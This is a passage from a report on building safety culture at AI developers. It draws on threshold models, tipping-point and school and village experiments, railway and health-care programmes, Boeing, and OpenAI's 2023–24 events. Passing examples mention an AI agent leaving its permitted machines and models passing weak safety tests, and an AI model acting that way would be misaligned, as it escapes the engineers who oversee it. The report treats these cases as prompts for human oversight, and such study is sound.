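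No study appears to have directly compared training with personal accountability. An AI developer could still copy part of the regime without waiting for a law. It could write down which executive answers for which risk, and its board could consider those responsibilities when setting pay. But without a regulator, the board itself would have to be willing to penalise its own chief executive.

### Courses on AI for directors

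Business schools now sell AI courses to board members. They are short and expensive, and they cover a great deal.

| | INSEAD | Cambridge |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 4 days | 3 days |
| Fee | €11,600 | £5,000 plus VAT |
| Intended for | Directors and senior leaders | Directors, senior executives, public-sector leaders and trustees |
| Main content | How AI creates value, how to judge a company's AI capabilities, and ethical and regulatory risks | Decisions under uncertainty, board structures, regulation, and two crisis or strategy simulations |
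| What participants take away | Tools to assess whether their organisation is ready for AI | An audit of their organisation's AI governance and a 90-day plan |

Much of INSEAD's *AI for Boards* course covers business strategy. Participants learn how AI can make a company more competitive and how to challenge managers who present AI-based analysis. They also discuss the board's duty to oversee ethical and legal risks. A director could finish the course better able to supervise AI and more eager for the company to adopt it quickly.

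Cambridge Judge Business School's *AI Governance for Boards and CXOs* deals more directly with the problems AI developers face. In one exercise, participants govern the development of AI and have to trade safety against speed while competing with others. Another simulates the crisis of November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, who returned within days. Participants also study the Boeing 737 MAX, including how information about an automated system did or did not reach the people in charge. They then pair up so that they can later ask each other whether they carried out their 90-day plans.

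Rehearsal and follow-up are promising because practice tends to change behaviour more than facts do. But neither school's course description reports any measured results, such as whether participants later asked management harder questions or delayed a risky project. Cambridge promises "greater confidence in governing AI at board level", but confidence can rise without better judgement. A director who feels able to challenge the engineers after three days, but can't tell a good answer from an evasive one, may reassure everyone too easily.

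Both courses serve directors of companies in general, most of which buy or use AI rather than build the most capable models. Such a director mainly needs to know whether a supplier's system is reliable and legal. The Cambridge course is advertised as teaching "informed challenge" without technical depth, which may be enough for a hospital trustee whose organisation is buying a scheduling tool. A director of an AI developer may have to judge whether a model passed its safety tests because it is safe or because the tests were poor. She would probably learn more about this from working through the company's own past test reports, including one that left out something important, with the rest of the board and an independent expert than from either course.

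## How many people must change before a norm does?

In the Texas hospital trial, executives' visits to some of the nurses did not clearly change attitudes across whole units. But people at work copy one another, and a new habit sometimes spreads quickly through a whole group. Where that happens, an AI developer would only have to reach a critical mass, the share of a group that must adopt a behaviour before the rest follow. Kotter guessed at such shares in writing about his guiding coalition. Sociologists have modelled the process more carefully and tested parts of it in experiments. Their work suggests that the share varies a great deal and that who changes first matters.

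### One reluctant person can stop a riot

Much of this research goes back to Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He assumed that people differ in how many others have to act before they will. He called this number a person's threshold, the point where the benefits of acting begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person. His main example was a riot, in which each new rioter lowers the next one's risk of arrest.

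In Granovetter's example, each person in a crowd of 100 has a threshold, the number of others who must riot before that person joins. There is one person at each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe a crowd of radicals in the first case and a deranged troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although the two crowds are almost identical.

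Raising a safety concern can work in the same way. Suppose most of the 100 engineers in a department have noticed that their safety tests run on an outdated version of the model. Each would say so at the weekly meeting if enough colleagues already had. One engineer speaks up. If someone else is willing to speak second, the complaint may spread to the whole department. If everyone else needs at least two people to go first, nobody joins in, the first engineer looks like a crank, and managers may conclude that nobody else is worried. An anonymous survey would show nearly the same opinions in both cases.

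A person's threshold is the share of the group that must act before they will. Let F(x) be the share of the group whose threshold is x or lower. If a share r has acted so far, the share acting at the next step is F(r), and the process stops when F(r) equals r. The average threshold is therefore a poor guide to the outcome. Granovetter calculated outcomes for groups of 100 whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25 people. When the thresholds were fairly close together, no more than about six people acted. Once their standard deviation, a measure of spread, passed roughly 12.2, the number jumped to nearly 100, and with still wider spreads it slowly fell again. Macy and Evtushenko's *Threshold Models Revised* credits him with shifting attention from people's average interest to how that interest varies among them.

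Chance also affects whether a norm changes. Suppose a large population has evenly spread thresholds, with 1% of people at each level from 0 to 99, and groups of 100 form from it at random. A group has a 37% chance of containing nobody with a threshold of 0, in which case nobody acts. It has a further 14% chance of containing exactly one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1, in which case only one person acts. In just over half of groups, therefore, at most one person acts, even though all the groups come from the same population. An AI developer that tried a course in one department and saw no change could easily be wrong to expect the same result in the next.

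These are mathematical results, not evidence about real offices. The simple model assumes that everyone can see what everyone else does, and it doesn't explain where thresholds come from. A company also can't measure thresholds well, because few engineers know how many colleagues would have to complain before they complained too. The model is more useful for explaining why similar departments behave differently than for predicting what any one of them will do.

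### The same ten trainees in three departments

Counting trainees is a poor way to judge a programme. Suppose a course makes engineers willing to raise a concern even if nobody else has, and a company trains ten engineers in each of three 100-person departments.

| Thresholds in the department | Engineers who speak up with no course | Engineers who speak up after ten take the course |
|---|---|---|
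| One each at 0, 3, 4 and so on up to 99, and two at 2 | 1 | 100 |
| Half wait for 5 colleagues and half wait for 80 | 0 | 55, if five trainees come from each half |
| Everyone waits for 15 colleagues | 0 | 10 |

Training five more people would bring in the whole department if everyone there waits for 15 colleagues to speak up first, but would add at most five people if half the engineers wait for 80. Real courses are also weaker than this imaginary one. If a course only makes people somewhat less cautious, its effect depends on whom it reaches. Ten engineers who used to wait for 90 colleagues and now wait for 70 will still say nothing, whereas one engineer who used to wait for two and now waits for one could start the whole chain in the first department.

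A research lead's reaction to the first complaint can also raise or lower everyone's threshold, even without a training course. In the first department, the norm would change if everyone who waits for others to complain first waited for one fewer person.

People can copy only behaviour they see. A confidential reporting channel protects the person who uses it, but it hides the report from colleagues who might otherwise have reported something too. A company could partly solve this by publishing how many reports it received each month and what it did about them.

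### A quarter of the players change a name

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested the theory with an online game in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. They recruited 194 people and placed them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, players were paired at random and looked at a picture of a face. Each typed a name for it without knowing what the other would type, then saw the other's answer. Players did not know how large their group was, and nobody asked them to agree on a name as a group.

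According to the *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), a player gained 10 cents if the two names matched and lost 10 cents if they did not, though total winnings could not fall below zero. The picture stayed the same throughout, and every group soon settled on one name. Then a few confederates of the researchers, whom the players could not identify, all began to type a different name and never switched back.

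In five groups, the confederates made up at most 21% of the players and failed each time, with an average of only 6% of the other players using the new name at the end. In the other five groups, the confederates made up between 25% and 31%, and most of the other players adopted the new name every time. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had only one more confederate than the minority that failed.

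This is good evidence that tipping points exist, which earlier researchers had mostly inferred from simulations and from observing social change. It is weaker evidence for the exact figure, since there were only ten groups. Centola and colleagues' model predicted a tipping point of about 24%, but it assumes that players choose the name they have met most often in their last 12 rounds. If they remember 100 rounds instead, the minority has to reach 40%. If they like the new name twice as much as the old one, less than 10% is enough. Centola and colleagues do not expect 25% to hold everywhere.

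### Why a quarter of the staff may not be enough

A more basic difference between the game and safety work is that players did not care which name they used as long as it matched their partner's. Once most people typed the new name, everyone else did better by switching. An engineer who investigates a strange test score loses an afternoon whether or not her colleagues do the same. If they are all careful, she may even feel freer to skip the check. Only some safety habits resemble the game. A shared term for an AI agent's unexpected login is a true convention, because it is useful only if other teams use it too. Speaking up partly resembles the game, since it becomes less risky as more people do it but still takes time and may annoy a manager.

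The confederates were also far more stubborn than most people who have taken a course. In a department of 200, a committed quarter would be 50 engineers who keep reporting small faults no matter how often their colleagues roll their eyes. If one in five trainees became that committed, the company would have to train 250 people to get 50, which is more than the department employs.

Finally, the players all had equal status and met at random, whereas engineers have a boss and mostly see their own team. Fifty committed engineers could fill five teams of ten, or be spread across twenty teams with two or three in each. Which works better probably depends on the behaviour. If an engineer needs to see several close colleagues stop a run before she would stop one, it makes sense to train whole teams, as Lewin recommended.

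Granovetter's model can also give friends more influence than other colleagues. Suppose an engineer will speak up once half of her 100 colleagues have, and 48 have done so. If 15 of her 20 friends are among them and each friend counts twice, the share she perceives is 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and she joins in. But friendships can also stop a behaviour from spreading. When Granovetter's team simulated groups with evenly spread thresholds and gave friends extra weight, the most common result was that only one person acted. A programme that relies on people copying each other therefore has to consider whose behaviour influences them most.

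### The students whom others notice

In psychology, a social referent is someone whose behaviour others watch to learn what is normal in the group. Shepherd (2015) describes social referents as highly connected, and reports that in an earlier school experiment, exposure to their behaviour changed how other students acted and what those students thought the group's norms were. That experiment, which EGAP's *Brief 05* summarises, used both referents who were widely known across the school and referents who were at the centre of a clique.

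A much larger experiment took place in 56 public middle schools in New Jersey in 2012–13. Paluck, Shepherd and Aronow (2020, *Changing Climates of Conflict*) randomly assigned 28 of the schools to a programme against bullying and other conflict. They first asked all 24,191 students at the 56 schools to pick from a list of their schoolmates up to ten with whom they had chosen to spend time in the last few weeks. They counted the 10% of students with the most nominations in each school as social referents.

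At each of the 28 schools, the researchers then drew up a group meant to represent about 15% of the students, with a limit of 64, and invited a random half to take part. This gave about 26 students per school, and the number of referents among them varied by chance. *The development and pilot testing of an adolescent bullying intervention in Indonesia*, a paper on a later version of the programme, reports that the original students listed the kinds of conflict they saw at their school, wrote slogans about them, and put the slogans on posters and online. The programme encouraged the students to become the public face of opposition to those conflicts.

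Paluck, Shepherd and Aronow first reported that disciplinary reports of conflict fell by 30%. Their 2018 *Correction* reduced this to 25% and stated that the overall effect was not statistically significant. The programme may have reduced conflict by a useful amount, but the fall could also be due to chance. Only 49 of the 56 schools had usable records, which makes such an effect harder to detect.

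The original paper, *Changing climates of conflict* (2016), also reports that the effect was stronger where more of the chosen students were social referents. This finding matters more for choosing whom to target than the overall figure does. Chance decided how many referents took part, so schools with more of them are unlikely to have had keener principals. But the comparison relies on at most 28 schools, and the overall effect is itself uncertain, which weakens any claim about where it was largest.

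### Asking villagers to name a friend

A company may not want to map who spends time with whom. In *Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments*, Airoldi and Christakis (2024) tested a shortcut, which is to pick a person at random, ask who her friends are, and choose one of them at random. On average, the friend has more friends than she does, because people with many friends get named more often. Suppose Ana is friends with Ben, Carla and Dan, who have no other friends. The four have 1.5 friends each on average. Picking one of them at random and then one of that person's friends leads to Ana three times out of four, and the people chosen this way have 2.5 friends on average.

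The experiment involved 24,702 people in 176 villages in Honduras. Health workers visited some households every month for 22 months to give advice on subjects such as pregnancy, newborn babies and diarrhoea. The researchers randomly assigned each village a share of households to visit (0, 5, 10, 20, 30, 50, 75 or 100%). They also randomly decided whether to pick each village's households by lot or through the friend method. About two years after the first survey, they measured 117 kinds of knowledge, attitudes and practices among everyone, including people no health worker had visited.

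The friend method did better on 34 of the 117 measures, where it needed about 7.4% fewer households to get the same result across the village. Among people in households without visits, who show most directly whether the advice spread, the average reduction was only 1.47%. The advantage was larger in villages where health workers visited few households. The friend method could therefore be worth using at a company that can train only one engineer in twenty, but it would hardly matter at one that plans to train half its staff.

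Airoldi and Christakis also suggest that reaching part of a village could have the same effect as reaching all of it. Villages with partial coverage came close to those with full coverage on 113 of the 117 measures. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the visits had a clear effect on the visited households for only 33 measures, and partial and full coverage will give similar results wherever visits change nothing.

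Knowledge passed between households more easily than practices did, and the spread of practices depended more on how many households received visits. If the same is true of engineers, a few well-placed people could let a whole department know that a confidential reporting channel exists. Getting engineers to stop suspicious test runs would probably require many more people to do so where their colleagues can see.

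### Finding social referents at an AI developer

These results suggest that a developer should consider training the engineers whom others notice, rather than the most senior ones or a random selection. An experienced engineer whom half the department asks for help with broken code may have nobody reporting to her. When she stops a run because an agent has left its permitted machines, her colleagues learn that an engineer they respect thinks stopping it is worth a day's delay. They learn little from a vice president's speech saying that anyone may stop a run, because vice presidents are expected to say that.

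The people with status and the people whom others watch may overlap very little. The overlap will vary between companies, and neither the school experiment nor the village experiment tested it, because neither compared well-connected people with senior ones. Senior staff also control schedules and promotions, so they can remove obstacles that a popular engineer cannot. If a referent stops a run and then gets a poor performance review, the department will learn not to stop runs.

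Who is identified as influential depends on the question asked. Paluck and colleagues asked students whom they chose to spend time with. At a company, a count of meetings or messages would mostly find managers and project coordinators, because people have to talk to them. Asking staff whose advice they seek when a result looks wrong would be better. Asking research leads to name the influential members of their teams would be quicker. *Network insiders and observers*, which compares students' nominations with teachers' choices, notes that asking a few observers costs less but may be less accurate. A research lead may well name the engineers who impress her rather than those their colleagues copy.

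Picking only the people with the most nominations can also be a mistake. Airoldi and Christakis note that popular people tend to know each other, so a list of them may concentrate on one part of the network. At a developer, the ten most popular engineers might all have joined in the same year and eat lunch together, while the team that tests agents has nobody on the list. The friend method spreads the choices more widely. It also needs less data, since the company could ask 50 random employees for a few names each instead of surveying everyone.

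### Resentment and loss of privacy

Executives could use a map of who listens to whom for purposes other than safety, such as finding out who might organise a protest or which friends of a departed critic still work at the company. The map would also reveal who has no friends at work. Staff who suspect any of this will either refuse to answer or choose names strategically, and they may trust the company less. An outside researcher could collect the names with staff's consent, give the company only a list of people to invite, and delete the rest. Even that list is sensitive, and in a small team people may guess who named whom.

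Some colleagues will resent the choice of engineers. Those left out may wonder why management considers them unimportant, and research leads may feel that the programme bypasses them. The chosen engineers take on extra work and some social risk, perhaps without extra time or pay. They could also lose the influence the company picked them for if their teams begin to see them as management's mouthpieces. Paluck told CNN (2016) that her team wanted the message to come from the students themselves, hoping this would change their schools' norms. A developer would similarly have to let its engineers choose which safety problems to raise, including ones that executives would rather not discuss.

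Referents can spread bad habits too. Training a widely admired engineer who is known for shipping quickly and ignoring warnings may do a lot of good if she changes, but a lot of harm if she jokes about the course afterwards. She should be free to decline, and the company should probably accept it if she does.

### Why this says little about release decisions

In all of these models and experiments, many people face a similar choice and can see what others do. But perhaps five executives make a release decision in private, and one of them may be able to overrule the rest. They have no large group to copy, and a quarter of them is only about one person, too few to form a critical mass.

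Thresholds may still affect what happens in the meeting. Suppose three of the five executives doubt a model is safe, but each will object only after somebody else has. None of them will speak, and the chief executive may believe everyone thinks the model is safe. Asking each executive to write down an opinion before the discussion would avoid this without requiring anyone to become braver. But if the chief executive learns of the three objections and releases the model anyway, changing the meeting's norm has achieved little.

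Engineers who share a norm can put pressure on executives through staff letters and threats to resign. These resemble the riot in Granovetter's threshold model, since each signature makes the next one safer. Whether executives give way then depends on how much they need the people who signed.

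## Do programmes that reach every level work better, and do they last?

Multi-level programmes act on workers, line managers and senior leaders together. This seems sensible, because what an engineer does depends partly on her research lead, and what the lead does depends partly on executives. Weaver's review of hospital studies found that most comprehensive programmes improved survey scores. The two best-documented multi-level programmes, on an American railway and in Dutch health care, also did better than no programme on some measures. But both changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell whether reaching every level helped.

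### A railway programme run by workers

In June 2004, a Union Pacific freight train passed a red signal near Macdona, Texas, and hit another train. A tank car split open and released chlorine, and the train's conductor and two people in a nearby house died. It was one of three fatal accidents in two years at the company's San Antonio unit, which had about 1,100 transport workers and 50 managers.

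*Transformation of Safety Culture on the San Antonio Service Unit* (Zuschlag, Ranney and colleagues, 2012) describes an industry in which managers gave orders and enforced them by threatening punishment. After an accident, managers tended to blame workers for breaking rules, and unions tended to blame working conditions. The law let injured workers sue their employer, which gave both sides a financial reason to argue this way. Workers knew most about the hazards but had good reason to keep quiet.

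From 2005, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the US railway regulator, sponsored a programme there called Clear Signal for Action. It had three parts:

- **Peer observation.** A committee of workers wrote a checklist of safe and risky acts, such as using a mobile phone while approaching a stop signal. Trained workers watched colleagues who had agreed to it, talked through what they saw, and wrote down the reasons for anything risky but not the person's name.
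- **Joint analysis of causes.** The committee looked for patterns in the checklists. If workers could have acted safely, it raised the matter with them directly. If conditions left them no choice, it passed the problem to a team of managers and workers. One result was a company policy of having air conditioning in the leading locomotive.
- **Manager development.** A consultant trained managers to coach workers on safety rather than rely on punishment.

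The two unions, one for train drivers and one for conductors and other crew, helped choose the committee, and a member of each union worked full-time as an organiser. The unions worried most that managers would use the observations to punish people, so workers kept control of the data. Even so, three members of the drivers' union threatened an organiser with official sanction in 2005. Two of the three changed their minds after attending the training.

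The FRA paid for the consultant and the evaluation. It also set up monthly calls in which the organisers could speak to regional and corporate managers, whom railway workers would rarely have reached otherwise.

### One yard accounts for the 81%

The evaluation covered a little over two years for main-line crews and about one year for crews in the yards, where workers sort and couple railway cars. Zuschlag and colleagues compared San Antonio with three other Union Pacific units, at Houston, Fort Worth and Livonia.

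| Measure | San Antonio | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Risky acts, as a share of those that fellow workers observed | Main line: 7.1% to 1.1%. Yards: 5.1% to 1.1% | None |
| Drivers losing their certification for offences such as speeding or passing a red signal | Down 79% | No fall in the other units |
| Derailments and similar incidents in yards | No significant fall across the unit | Significant rise at Livonia, no significant change at Houston or Fort Worth |
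| The same incidents at San Antonio's main yards | Eagle Pass: down 81%. San Antonio city: down 32%. Laredo: no significant change | Yards compared with one another |
| Injuries | Fell | Fell about as fast |

The 81% comes from Eagle Pass, a yard with 27 workers. It had 24 incidents in roughly the two years before the programme and three in roughly the year after. The Volpe Center, the government research centre that evaluated the programme, nevertheless presents the figure in its public summary as a result for the whole site. Beckel and colleagues repeat it without mentioning that it comes from one small yard.

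The reported 80% fall in risky acts comes from workers' observations of each other. Experienced observers were if anything stricter than new ones when rating test videos, so growing leniency does not explain the fall. But workers knew that a colleague was watching, and may have been less careful at other times. In managers' own tests of whether workers followed the rules, failures fell in the first year but rose in the second. Zuschlag and colleagues distrust these tests because managers tended to hold them where they expected workers to fail.

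The fall in lost certifications is more convincing. It comes from company records, and it did not happen in the other units, which had the same new operating rules and harsher penalties. At San Antonio, certifications lost for unrelated reasons, such as drugs or alcohol, did not fall. This is what one would expect if the programme had changed the particular habits it targeted. The recent deaths and new local leaders at San Antonio could still have contributed.

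The comparison is much weaker for the yards. Houston and Livonia had started similar programmes of their own, and Fort Worth had new managers who tried to prevent accidents rather than just react to them. The evaluation was also not fully independent, since the FRA official who managed the project co-wrote it.

The evidence that the culture changed is mixed. Workers told interviewers that they trusted managers more, but their average rating of relations with management rose only from 2.65 to 2.88 on a five-point scale, still below neutral. Two sets of survey questions about safety norms showed no change, though one was unreliable and scores on the other were already close to the maximum.

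The programme got these results even though it trained only just over half the workers. A typical main-line worker had a feedback session about once every seven months, although the original goal was once a month. By the end, the programme took up about 0.8% of the department's working time.

### Workers, managers or repairs?

At Eagle Pass, peer observation started around the time new local leaders took over, and the company also spent heavily on repairing the yard. Any of these could have reduced derailments. Zuschlag and colleagues object that separating them is misleading, because the new leaders chose to support the programme and the workers' committee had alerted managers to the yard's problems. This is a fair defence of the whole package, but it doesn't help a company that can afford only part of it.

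An earlier pilot among baggage workers at Amtrak's Chicago station, evaluated in 2001–2005, used peer feedback and joint problem-solving but had no leadership training (Coplen, Ranney and Zuschlag, *Clear Signal for Action*, 2010). Injuries still fell after workers took the course, and fell further as the number of feedback sessions grew. Manager training may therefore not be essential, though managers presumably still had to approve repairs, and something else may have reduced injuries over the same years.

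The method also seems to work in more than one place. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Safe Practices, Operating Rule Compliance, and Derailment Rates Improve at Union Pacific* (2009) describes its use with managers and yard crews at Livonia from 2006. Zuschlag and colleagues report that incidents at one Livonia yard fell as much as they did at Eagle Pass, but did not change at yards in the same unit that lacked the programme.

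### Six months in Dutch health care

Bronkhorst and colleagues tested a multi-level programme at five Dutch organisations: a hospital, a mental health provider, a home-care provider and two that cared for disabled people. The programme addressed risks to staff rather than patients, including back strain, stress and violence from clients. Of the 91 teams in the study, 46 took part in the programme and 45 worked as usual. Four of the organisations assigned teams at random, and the fifth asked supervisors whether they were interested in taking part.

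The programme ran for six months and worked at three levels. Every two months, a few members of each team met a board member or senior manager for 30 to 60 minutes to talk about safety. Supervisors had three half-day sessions on safety leadership, which included role play. Team members held anonymous online discussions of statements such as "The prevention of work stress is the responsibility of the employer", then met their supervisor to talk about the results.

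The programme had a statistically significant but small effect. On a five-point scale, safety climate rose from 3.41 to 3.46 in the teams that took part and fell from 3.36 to 3.28 in the control group. Self-reported safe behaviour rose from 3.30 to 3.36 in the teams that took part and fell from 3.29 to 3.22 in the control group. At least half of each difference came from the control group's decline. Bronkhorst and colleagues suggest that filling in surveys while nothing else happened may have made the control group think their employer treated safety as paperwork. If so, part of the difference came from harm done by the surveys. Only 520 of the 1,323 staff answered both surveys, so the results may not represent everyone.

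Staff in the programme became more willing to do extra safety work, but no better at following safety rules. Staff who participate more in safety work don't necessarily have fewer accidents. In a 2015 study by Nielsen and colleagues, participation improved, but the fall in injuries was not statistically significant.

The separate scores don't clearly show which level mattered. Staff thought that senior managers gave safety more priority and that their colleagues cared more about it, but saw no clear change in their supervisors' commitment. The visits and team discussions may have worked while the supervisor training didn't, or the training may have improved the discussions, since supervisors led the team meetings. Bronkhorst and colleagues also think that the final survey, two months after the last training session, may have come too early for staff to notice a change in their supervisors.

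Some teams may also have carried out the programme more enthusiastically than others. Staff who said the programme had changed working procedures, or that their supervisor had supported it, reported better climate and behaviour afterwards. This fits the idea that staff respond to visible change, but the same people answered all the questions, so those who felt positive about their workplace may have given higher scores throughout.

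### What comparison would separate the levels?

Bronkhorst and colleagues acknowledge they cannot separate the effects of the three activities, and recommend giving different groups different parts of the programme. Suppose researchers randomly divide 40 hospital wards into four groups. Ten wards train their staff, ten train their supervisors, ten do both, and ten do neither. Afterwards, wards with no training report 20% of their near misses, and wards that trained only staff or only supervisors report 30%.

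| Near misses reported by wards that did both | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| 30% | Either kind of training is enough, and the other adds nothing |
| 40% | The two effects simply add up |
| 60% | Each kind of training makes the other work better |

Only the last result would show that the levels reinforce each other. The Dutch study had only the equivalent of the wards that did both and those that did neither, so its results could not distinguish between these possibilities.

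A fair comparison also has to account for time, because wards that do both kinds of training spend more hours on safety. They might improve just as much if they spent all those hours training supervisors. Researchers would therefore need another group that trains only one level, for as many hours as the combined programme takes.

The effect of involving senior leaders is harder to test because all the wards in a hospital have the same chief executive. Researchers would have to randomise whole hospitals, and would probably need dozens of them. This may be why companies have to rely on weaker evidence. For example, Bronkhorst and colleagues cite Hale and colleagues, who compared successful and unsuccessful programmes and found that the successful ones tended to involve staff at all levels. But a company that already has good relations between staff and managers may find it easier both to involve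 everyone and to improve safety.

### When the programme covers everyone but doesn't reach them

A company can have a formal safety system for its whole workforce that some employees don't understand or trust, as Boeing did. After two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people, Congress required an expert panel to review the company's safety culture. In February 2024, the panel reported a "disconnect" between senior management and other staff. The safety system's procedures and training were complicated and kept changing, which confused employees. Some also doubted that they could report problems without retaliation.

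A few weeks before the report came out, a panel covering an unused door blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had not put back four bolts. In June 2025, the US National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing's failure to give factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. That September, the FAA proposed fines of about $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged, among other things, that an employee had pressed a colleague responsible for safety approvals to sign off an aircraft that the colleague had found did not meet the standards, so that Boeing could keep to its delivery schedule. In October 2025, the FAA let Boeing increase production of the 737 MAX from 38 to 42 a month.

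The alleged pressure over the delivery date at Boeing is what Edgar Schein's theory would predict when managers' everyday priorities conflict with what the company teaches. Counting how many staff have completed the training would not reveal this problem. But Boeing is a single case, and the company might have done worse without its safety programme.

Regulators can have a similar gap. When the FAA's safety office surveyed its staff in 2022, they described a more passive and defensive culture than senior managers wanted, according to the National Academies' *Safety Culture* (2024). Only 30% replied, so the true gap may be larger or smaller.

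### Do the effects last?

At San Antonio, workers' risky acts and drivers' lost certifications kept falling for more than two years. This is good evidence that a programme's effects don't have to fade while it is running. But feedback sessions continued throughout, so nobody knows how long workers would have kept their new habits without them.

The Dutch trial's entry in the register Onderzoek met Mensen lists follow-ups planned for six and twelve months after the programme, but the 2018 article gives only the results from immediately afterwards. The study's funder, the IZZ Foundation (2018), later presented six-month figures for ten organisations and 235 teams, with climate up 4.9% and health and safety behaviour up 12.1%. It showed no comparison group, so other changes at those organisations could account for the improvement. Improvements at six months may also not last, as Hammer's nursing-home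 study found.

NASA set up a safety-culture programme after the Columbia space shuttle disaster. Beckel and colleagues note that it is now in its sixteenth year, which they take as a hopeful sign. The programme's longevity shows that an organisation can sustain regular surveys, awards and staff education for many years, but not that staff behave more safely as a result.

Even if individuals keep their habits, the workforce changes. If an AI developer trains all its staff once and 15% leave each year, about 61% of those trained will still be there after three years. If it doubles in size within a year, half its workforce will not have taken the course, even if nobody leaves. New staff may learn good habits from colleagues, but they can also learn to ignore the rules their colleagues ignore.

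New staff can also make change easier. Many workers had joined the San Antonio unit shortly before its programme began, and Zuschlag and colleagues think they were more willing to try it because they hadn't spent years in the old culture. A company might therefore benefit from teaching new staff its safety routines in their first weeks, before they pick up other routines.

Changes of leadership can end a programme much faster. Senior railway managers traditionally move to a new post about every 18 months, often before anyone can tell whether their safety projects have worked. Workers learn to treat each new project as a passing fashion and put little effort into it. In a study that Beckel and colleagues describe, leaders in the US Department of Defense also named leadership turnover and shifting priorities among the obstacles to cultural change. That study used staff surveys and focus groups,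 so it shows what these leaders believed rather than how much harm turnover did.

The San Antonio programme survived several such threats, partly because workers ran it and its organisers could bargain. When regional managers worried about its cost, the committee cut its administrative spending and got a matching increase in its budget. When the company introduced a safety programme for all its units, local managers helped the organisers join it without giving up the parts that workers valued most. Zuschlag and colleagues judged that the programme could last, but their main evaluation ended in December 2007, so they could not test this over the long term.

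An AI developer could copy some of this by giving staff a protected budget for safety projects and a direct line to the board, so that a new head of research could not quietly drop the projects. These protections would help less if the board or chief executive lost interest, because they could remove both. At San Antonio, the regulator had paid for the consultant and kept senior managers on monthly calls, which made it harder for those managers to lose interest in the first two years.

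## What has changed safety practice at AI developers so far?

At San Antonio, a regulator paid for a safety-culture programme and measured the results. As of December 2026, no AI developer appears to have published an evaluation of such a programme or the results of a safety-climate survey of its staff. This finding is provisional, since a developer could run a course without announcing it or mention one only in a legal filing. Safety practice at these companies has changed several times since 2023, for better and for worse, and we can often identify who changed it. None of these changes tests a safety-culture programme, and we can learn more from them about who has power over safety decisions than about what staff believe.

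### What developers have described

Developers' documents contain a few elements of a possible safety-culture programme. Stelling and colleagues found that only xAI's safety framework mentioned employee surveys, and they scored it 50% for risk culture. But xAI planned to ask staff for forecasts of AI progress, such as future benchmark results, rather than whether their managers took safety seriously.

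Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists the company's goals, as of October 2026, for security, investigations of misuse, internal monitoring and public policy. None of the published goals concerns staff training or culture, though Anthropic redacts parts of the public version and gives the full one to every full-time employee. Anthropic hopes that public goals will act as a "forcing function", so that departments with different bosses coordinate because the company has publicly committed to them. Like a safety-culture programme, the roadmap is meant to change the organisation, but it tries to change the company's priorities rather than staff attitudes.

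One goal is to keep central records of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by employees and AI systems. Reviewers could also use these records to check how engineers handled odd test results, but engineers might then stop writing down their doubts, as they might if reviewers read their private messages.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from disasters in other industries, warns against treating safety culture as a component that a company can install to get a predictable reduction in risk. It describes culture as what makes a safety action seem legitimate, for example when a junior pilot overrides a senior one. If this is right, even an excellent course would not guarantee a good culture, and a developer could have one without any formal programme.

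### When OpenAI's staff overruled the board

In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its formal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. According to The Irish Times' *OpenAI creates committee to monitor safety of its artificial intelligence models* (2024), Altman had clashed with the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, over how quickly to develop products and how to limit harms. Most of OpenAI's employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. He returned within days, and most of the directors left.

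A board's legal authority therefore gives it little power if most of the staff can leave together. AI developers may be especially vulnerable to this, because much of their value lies in researchers whom any rival would gladly hire.

We can learn much less about culture from the episode. Staff may have signed the letter out of loyalty to Altman, out of anger at a board that barely explained itself, or because they stood to make money from a planned share sale. Sutskever, who had helped remove Altman, also signed. This fits Granovetter's threshold model, in which people join a collective action once enough others have joined, but Sutskever may just have changed his mind. We can't tell from the letter how many signatories thought the company was careful enough.

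A course for directors would probably not have changed the outcome, because they already knew how to use their powers but lacked staff who understood and accepted their reasons. This is a reason for programmes to reach well beyond the board, though we can't tell from a single case how far.

### Resignations and a launch date

In May 2024, Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI and criticised its safety culture. He and Ilya Sutskever had led the team working on long-term threats from superhuman AI, and Leike wrote that the team had been "struggling" for computing power. After both men left, OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work elsewhere. The Irish Times reports that within weeks the company had set up a board committee on safety and dropped a policy that cancelled the shares of former employees who spoke out against the company.

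At first, the committee had three directors and six employees, including Altman, the chief executive, who therefore helped to review his own company's safeguards. By late 2025, it could reverse management's decisions, which is a real change in formal power. After the share policy ended, former staff risked less money by criticising the company. But Leike had complained about a shortage of computing power, and neither change provided more. Resigning also has a drawback for safety, because the company loses the person most willing to argue for it.

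In June 2024, seven former and four current OpenAI employees signed an open letter that asked AI companies for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board and a culture of open criticism. Techopedia's *OpenAI Defends its Safeguards and Safety Record* notes that many of them withheld their names, which suggests they did not feel safe criticising the company. OpenAI replied that it welcomed rigorous debate. It has since published a policy on raising concerns, dated October 2024, though the letter may not have been the reason. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), Anthropic and xAI answered that they had such policies but kept them private. Outsiders can check what a published policy promises, but they can't learn from it whether staff trust it.

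Executives' power over everyday safety work was clearest in the launch of GPT-4 Omni that May. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* summarises a Washington Post report in which anonymous employees said the company had compressed its safety tests into a week to meet the launch date. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. A spokeswoman denied that the company had cut corners. A member of the testing team said they had completed all the tests, but that this was "just not the best way to do it".

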